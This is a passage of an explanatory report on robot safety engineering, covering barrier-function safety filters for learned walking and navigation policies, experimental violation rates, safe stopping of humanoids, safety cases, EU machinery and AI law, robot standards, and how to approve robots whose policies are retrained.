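*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter on a Unitree H1 humanoid. The robot's walking policy had already been trained with a method that discourages limit violations. The policy acted 40 times a second, and the filter checked its commands 400 times a second against limits on joint position, joint speed, motor torque and collisions between body parts. Two versions of the filter ran for about a minute each. One chose the permitted command closest to the policy's in torque, and the other chose the closest in acceleration.

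| Violations per second on the real robot | Policy alone | Filter, closest torque | Filter, closest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

In simulation, both versions reduced violations from 3.14 per second to zero. On the real robot, the only remaining violations were of joint speed, and the acceleration version had more of these than the policy alone.

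The filter's guarantee assumes an accurate model of the robot. The manufacturer's description of the H1 was off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight, and the researchers could only partly correct it. Their software also estimated outside forces and modelling errors as the robot walked, but the estimate lagged when a foot hit the ground, and they think this lag contributed to the speed violations.

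Muraccioli and colleagues show that when errors are limited in size, the robot may exceed its limits, but only slightly. In the one-dimensional example, if the person drifts towards the robot at 0.2 m/s and the filter does not account for it, the robot can end up 0.2/2 = 0.1 m inside the minimum distance. A higher rate would reduce this intrusion but require harder braking.

### Training with the filter, then removing it

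Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, released in October and later revised, use a filter during training so that the policy learns to respect the limit on its own. The simulated robot carries out the filtered action, and the reward includes a penalty if the policy's proposal needed correcting. For the approaching robot, let v be the proposed speed, L the highest permitted speed and v_safe the speed after filtering. The penalty, before weighting, is

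$$r = \min(L - v,\,0) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - v_{\text{safe}})^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

where σ sets how quickly the second part grows. At 0.8 m, any proposal up to 1 m/s has no penalty. With σ = 0.5, a proposal of 1.5 m/s gets −0.5 from the first part and −0.63 from the rest.

The researchers compared several ways of training on a simulated navigation task, in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

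| Used in training | Success with the filter kept | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Training with the filter alone gave the policy no incentive to avoid obstacles, because the filter corrected its mistakes without reducing its reward. When the filter was removed, this policy did worse than one trained without a filter. Adding the penalty solved most of this problem, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

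The gap between 91.9% and 92.7% could easily be chance, so most of the improvement without a filter came from the penalty. Filtering during training helped more clearly when the researchers disturbed the movement at random. Success without a filter was then 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations while the policy was learning.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. The real robot walked around obstacles even when its speed commands would have taken it into them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm risers, while a policy trained without the filter and penalty caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues do not report how many attempts the robot made, so these demonstrations do not give a failure rate.

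*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to help a G1 balance while carrying heavy loads. Its barrier is based on the *capture point*, roughly where the robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. In simulated push tests, the farthest this point moved outside the area supported by the feet averaged 16 cm, compared with 25 cm without the barrier. The largest push the robot withstood from every direction rose from 110 to 130 newtons. However, the robot followed movement commands less accurately when forces acted on its wrists.

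An engineer can justify relying on the limit while a filter is running by checking the sensors, the model and a short program. Without a filter, the policy only tends to obey the limit, so the engineer again needs proofs or trials after every update. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their barrier "provides no runtime safety guarantee", because the finished policy runs without a filter.

Yang and colleagues argue that noisy estimates of the robot's state make run-time filters hard to use on hardware, whereas a policy can learn to act safely on noisy readings. This is a good reason to train with noise, but a bad reading can also mislead a policy. Their navigation results support training with the filter and penalty, then keeping the filter at run time, though that test did not include sensor errors.

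### Stuck robots and impossible commands

A filter can leave a robot stuck. If someone stands in a doorway and the policy keeps commanding the robot to go straight ahead, the filter might stop it 0.3 m away, where it waits until the person moves. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle endlessly or keep moving farther away. A route planner can help by choosing another door, and a monitor can call for human help when the robot stops making progress.

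Overcaution depends partly on tuning. If the engineer raises the rate from 2 to 5 per second, the speed limit at 0.8 m rises from 1 to 2.5 m/s. But a robot approaching at the limit then has to brake at 5 m/s² when moving at 1 m/s, compared with 2 m/s² before. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter with a single setting for how strongly it intervenes.

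A filter doesn't have to interfere much in ordinary use. Muraccioli and colleagues also tested their filter on a robot arm reaching between two targets, and found that it did not measurably change the arm's movement. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered a shutdown, while the filter kept the joint within its range.

Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. If a person 0.8 m away walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s to satisfy the barrier condition. If a wall is behind the robot, the filter has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives ways to check in advance that a solution exists throughout a region. Its results apply to systems with linear equations of motion, but a walking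 robot's equations are nonlinear.

In Muraccioli and colleagues' simulated tests on uneven ground, the filter had no solution about 5% of the time for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. In those cases, the robot either damped its joint movements or went back to the policy's own commands with the torque capped. Neither fallback has the filter's guarantee, and the choice between them did not significantly affect how long the robot kept walking.

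### Limits nobody wrote down

A filter enforces only the limits it contains. Muraccioli and colleagues commanded a simulated H1, controlled by a policy trained with smaller safety margins, to walk fast on flat ground. Without the filter, 84% of trials ended because a joint exceeded its limits and 16% because body parts collided. With the filter, the robot broke none of these limits, but every trial ended in a fall. The median time before a trial ended rose only from 2.6 seconds to about 3.

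The researchers had not set a limit for staying upright. Engineers can add a balance limit, such as one based on the capture point, but it relies on a simplified model of the robot. Each additional limit makes it more likely that the filter will have no solution. Some requirements, such as not startling a child, have no usable formula.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power to a factory arm, known as a category 0 stop, can usually make it safe. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that doing this to a walking humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard. A robot 1.7 m tall that topples can hit someone 1.5 m away, even if it has always kept the required 0.3 m distance.

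Agility Robotics had this problem with its humanoid, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, it first added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. The company later put a safety computer on board to step in when the main control system makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cuts the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

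A robot needs space to make a controlled stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for the legged robot RBQ, tells users to allow up to about 1 m on flat ground and possibly more on slopes. To stay 0.3 m from a person standing still, such a robot would have to begin its stop 1.3 m away.

Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility's Digit 5, announced in September 2026, monitors its surroundings for people and can move out of the way, stop or sit down. A seated robot has less far to fall, but it needs working motors and balance control to sit down. If the fault is in the balance controller, a command to sit may not prevent a fall, and people are safe only if they are already out of reach.

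## Getting a learning robot approved, and keeping it approved

Before a robot works near people, its manufacturer usually has to convince an outside assessor that it is safe enough. The assessor may be a safety engineer at the customer's factory or an inspector from an independent testing body. Proofs, trials and run-time limits each support part of the case, and the assessor has to see how they fit together.

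An assessor first asks what the robot is for and where it will work. The answer must be specific enough to determine which trials are relevant, such as "moves parcels of up to 5 kg from a conveyor to a bench, indoors, beside trained adults" rather than "packs parcels". The next step is to list the hazards, such as the arm hitting someone's head, the gripper trapping a finger or a parcel landing on a foot. The manufacturer must then supply evidence that it has dealt with each hazard, and a rule for what happens when the robot's software, hardware or workplace changes.

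The evidence also has to take into account how much the robot will be used. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. To make only one, it would have to act as intended 99.99% of the time. The assessor needs to know what kind of mistakes the robot makes too, since misplacing a parcel matters much less than hitting someone on the head.

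### The safety case

A *safety case* is a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

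For the packing arm, the broad claim is that it will not injure anyone at the bench. A narrower claim might be that it moves at no more than 0.25 m/s whenever a person is within a metre. The evidence would include tests of the scanner that detects people, a check of the program that limits the speed, and measurements of how quickly the arm brakes. The document also has to state its assumptions, for example that nobody stacks boxes in front of the scanner. If somebody does, the check of the speed limiter is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

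A safety case can fail if its writers have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in the air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. A robot manufacturer could make the same mistake by collecting successful trials and never searching for failures.

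### What the EU requires from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January in the original text. It exempts machines specially built for temporary research use in a laboratory, but not products that companies develop from them.

According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), the European Commission proposed the law partly because it doubted whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale, and was concerned that software updates change how a machine behaves after sale.

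The law deals with the first problem by requiring the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's "self-evolving behaviour". For example, a manufacturer that designs an arm to learn faster packing on site has to consider, before selling it, that a faster arm hits harder, takes longer to stop and may throw a badly gripped parcel. The manufacturer does not have to predict the arm's exact movements, which would usually be impossible.

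The European Union adds more specific rules for the control systems of self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

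Other requirements apply to all machines. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A log must show which versions of the safety software were installed over the past five years. These requirements favour designs in which learning cannot alter the safety limits, such as a separate filter that keeps the arm over its bench whatever action the policy outputs.

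The Regulation also requires that errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations". This general requirement is much harder to meet, because nobody can show that a large neural network acting alone satisfies it. If the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the design has to come as close to it as possible, but the Regulation does not specify what failure rate would be close enough.

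The manufacturer's technical file must contain the risk assessment, protective measures and test reports, so it can draw on most of the same material as a safety case. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, data, development and testing. Authorities can ask for the source code or programming logic of safety software. But the Regulation defines source code as something people can understand, and a network's weights do not fit that description.

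### Which components need an outside assessment

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For some listed components, they must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. The table shows how the European Union's lists apply to three parts of a packing robot.

| Component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Reward-trained packing policy, with separate safety controls | The manufacturer |
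| Conventional laser scanner that detects people, sold separately | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the requirements and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| Learned camera system that detects people and stops the arm, if it counts as self-evolving | A notified body |

*Harmonised standards* are technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting its legal requirements. In the third case, if the camera system is built into the robot, the notified body examines only that system.

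The exact wording of the third category is "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The Regulation's list of definitions omits "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network with frozen weights counts. Intertek (2025), a certification company, favours a reading based on what the technology can do, under which a model frozen before sale could still count. Intertek also notes that most machine-learning systems in use have fixed parameters, so the category covers many ordinary products on this reading but very few on a narrow one.

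The answer matters less for a person detector sold separately. Even on the narrow reading, its manufacturer needs a notified body without suitable harmonised standards, because the product is a device for detecting people. For a frozen detector built into a robot, the narrow reading could let the manufacturer assess everything itself.

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters, on topics including cybersecurity and vibration, on 5 November 2026. The guide's editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-based safety functions.

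### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its own requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that act as safety components in machines. A learned person detector could therefore have come under both the AI Act and machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Machinery law is now the main law for AI in machinery, and most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to it directly.

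Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight, robustness and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, possibly for 18 months, manufacturers will work with the Machinery Regulation's much shorter rules on self-evolving behaviour.

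EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. It adds that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. No harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are available yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on those developed for the AI Act, where they exist.

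The change was an amendment introduced at short notice, and it remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, which represents occupational-safety interests in German standardisation. The digital-rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus deal* that the deal moves AI in machinery away from rules that apply across all sectors. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) sees a more limited effect, with no immediate new obligations for machinery in general. Both views could be right, since the practical result depends on requirements that do not exist yet.

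### What the robot standards cover

Standards turn general duties into requirements that engineers can test. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, updated in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other the installed application, including work alongside people. Designers have to identify the robot's safety functions, such as a protective stop or a speed limit, and make each one reliable enough for the risk.

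A common reliability requirement for such functions is *performance level d*, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers calculate this mainly from hardware failure rates, and they limit software faults through careful development and review. A neural network can fail to recognise a crouching person even when all its hardware works, and a reviewer can't find the mistake by reading the weights. Under the rule of three, showing the required rate by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for one robot.

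ISO 10218 does not set out how to train, test or update a learned policy. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by using the policy for packing and conventional equipment to protect people. If a network performs the safety function, the manufacturer must justify it another way.

A robot that has to balance needs further rules, because cutting its power can make it fall. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots of this kind, whether they have legs or wheels. According to the proposal, available from the British trade association MTA, no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development at the time. By June 2026 the standard was at the committee-draft stage, when the text can still change considerably. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European version, on which work began in January 2026.

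The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home. A second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications. The published scope does not distinguish a learned balance controller from one written by hand. Unless the final text makes that distinction, an assessor will have to judge the learned controller by other means.

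Manufacturers are already designing humanoids to work close to people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes one, Agility's Digit 5. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months but considers the standards nowhere near ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

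China plans to make some of its rules mandatory. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on a compulsory standard for the ethical design of humanoids. Eight other standards are planned, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. The ethics standard would cover algorithms and responsibility for harm, and would require every robot to have a permanent identification code. The code would help investigators identify a robot after an accident, but they would also need to know which version of the policy it was running.

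### A robot arm retrained overnight

Suppose an assessor has approved the packing arm with policy A. The arm records 2,000 attempts during the day, and overnight the manufacturer's software uses them to retrain the policy. In the morning the arm starts work with policy B, which packs 8% faster. Much of the evidence in the safety case is about policy A, which the arm no longer uses.

| Claim | Evidence from policy A | Does it support policy B? |
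|---|---|---|
| The arm stays below 0.25 m/s near people | Tests of the scanner, speed limiter and brakes | Yes, if these parts and the loads are unchanged |
| The arm itself stays over the bench | Test of a separate position limiter | Yes, if the limiter is unchanged |
| The arm drops fewer than 1% of parcels | 300 trials without a drop | No |
| The arm can still pack rarely seen fragile goods | 100 successful trials | No, because retraining can cause forgetting |
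| A monitor detects 90% of failures | Recordings of policy A's failures | No, because policy B may fail differently |

Even the first two claims need to be checked again. Policy A might have held long boxes in the middle, while policy B holds them by one end because that is quicker. The arm would still be over the bench, but the box could stick out into the aisle at head height. The position limiter would not react because it tracks only the arm.

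If each trial takes 30 seconds, repeating the 300 drop trials takes two and a half hours. The manufacturer could not do this every morning without losing much of the benefit of the faster policy. It also could not retrain until a policy passes, because a policy can pass by luck. If the software produces 20 policies that each drop 1% of parcels, and runs 300 trials of each, there is about a 63% chance that at least one policy finishes its trials without a drop.

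The simplest solution is to *freeze* policy A, which keeps the evidence valid for as long as the conditions of use stay the same. But then the arm also keeps every fault that users discover. Koetsier reports the views of Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that people should trust companies that can show how their robots learn from unexpected situations and failures. His company has a commercial interest in that work, but the point is reasonable, because a manufacturer that knows its robot drops glass jars should be allowed to fix the fault.

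*Staged updates* let the robots improve, but more slowly. The manufacturer might collect data for three months, train one new policy and repeat all the tests that depend on the weights. It would then install the policy on a single arm, watch that arm for a week and, if nothing goes wrong, install the policy on the others. Policy A would stay in storage so that the manufacturer could restore it within minutes.

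### Agreeing changes in advance

A third approach is to agree on the changes before making them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, under a law passed in 2022. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

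A similar plan for the packing arm might let the software change the grasping network but not the scanner, the speed limiter or the reward. Each new policy would have to pass 300 drop trials and a separate set of trials with fragile goods and long boxes. The plan might allow only one candidate a month, because repeated attempts could produce a lucky pass. If the candidate failed, the arm would keep its current policy. Nightly training could continue, but the arm would not use a new policy until that policy had passed the monthly test.

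EU machinery law has no equivalent procedure for approving a plan of changes, but it treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. It counts a change as a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. Monthly retraining that the manufacturer planned would therefore not qualify. The manufacturer must still have covered the retraining's foreseeable hazards in the original risk assessment, so a plan that permits almost any change would need evidence about almost any behaviour.

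Suppose instead that the warehouse itself retrains the arm to throw parcels into a bin, which the manufacturer never planned. If throwing is dangerous enough to require a new light curtain, and connecting it means modifying the safety controls, the change is a substantial modification. The warehouse then takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer for the modified arm and must reassess it. A private individual who modifies a robot for personal use is exempt from those duties, though bystanders face the same risk.

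The AI Act has a clearer exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The Digital Omnibus does not include this exception among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The Commission could still add something similar, and manufacturers of learning robots would benefit from knowing how detailed a plan for future changes has to be.

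### Whether learned components should perform safety functions

Some engineers would let a policy learn the task but keep all learned components out of the functions that protect people. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, partly supports this approach. It lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three highest of its four safety levels. Designers can depart from this recommendation if they give reasons, and it covers only one use of AI, but it reflects a wider principle that safety functions should be simple enough to analyse completely.

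Others would allow learned components given enough evidence for them. The Machinery Regulation takes this position by providing a route to approval for self-evolving safety components. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. The first can meet existing safety standards, the second needs additional methods to cover what those standards don't, and the third has no known adequate methods. A small network with a narrow job might reach the second class, but it is hard to see how a policy with billions of weights could.

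In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a more detailed method called AMLAS. It builds a safety case for a learned component in stages, from the component's safety requirements through its training data to its behaviour once installed. AMLAS was written mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before use, so it suits a person detector better than a reward-trained policy, whose training data depends on its own actions.

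The strongest reason for allowing learned components in safety systems is that some protective tasks are very hard to do without them. A laser scanner near the floor can detect legs, but it may miss someone leaning over the bench from the other side, and it can't distinguish a child from a cardboard box. A camera with a trained network can usually detect the person leaning over and distinguish the child from the box. Excluding the network would make the safety system easier to verify but leave some people less protected.

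For a fixed arm, a manufacturer can get much of the network's benefit without relying on it for safety. The scanner and the speed limiter enforce the basic requirement, and the network is allowed only to slow the arm further or stop it sooner. If the network misses someone, the arm is no more dangerous than with the scanner alone, and a false alarm delays the arm by a few seconds.

This arrangement works because an arm bolted to a bench can stop safely at any moment. A humanoid halfway down a staircase cannot stop safely, so if its balance policy is learned, its safety depends on that policy continuing to work. The manufacturer has to provide either a conventional controller that can take over in mid-step or enough evidence that the learned one is reliable. If it can do neither, it has to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.
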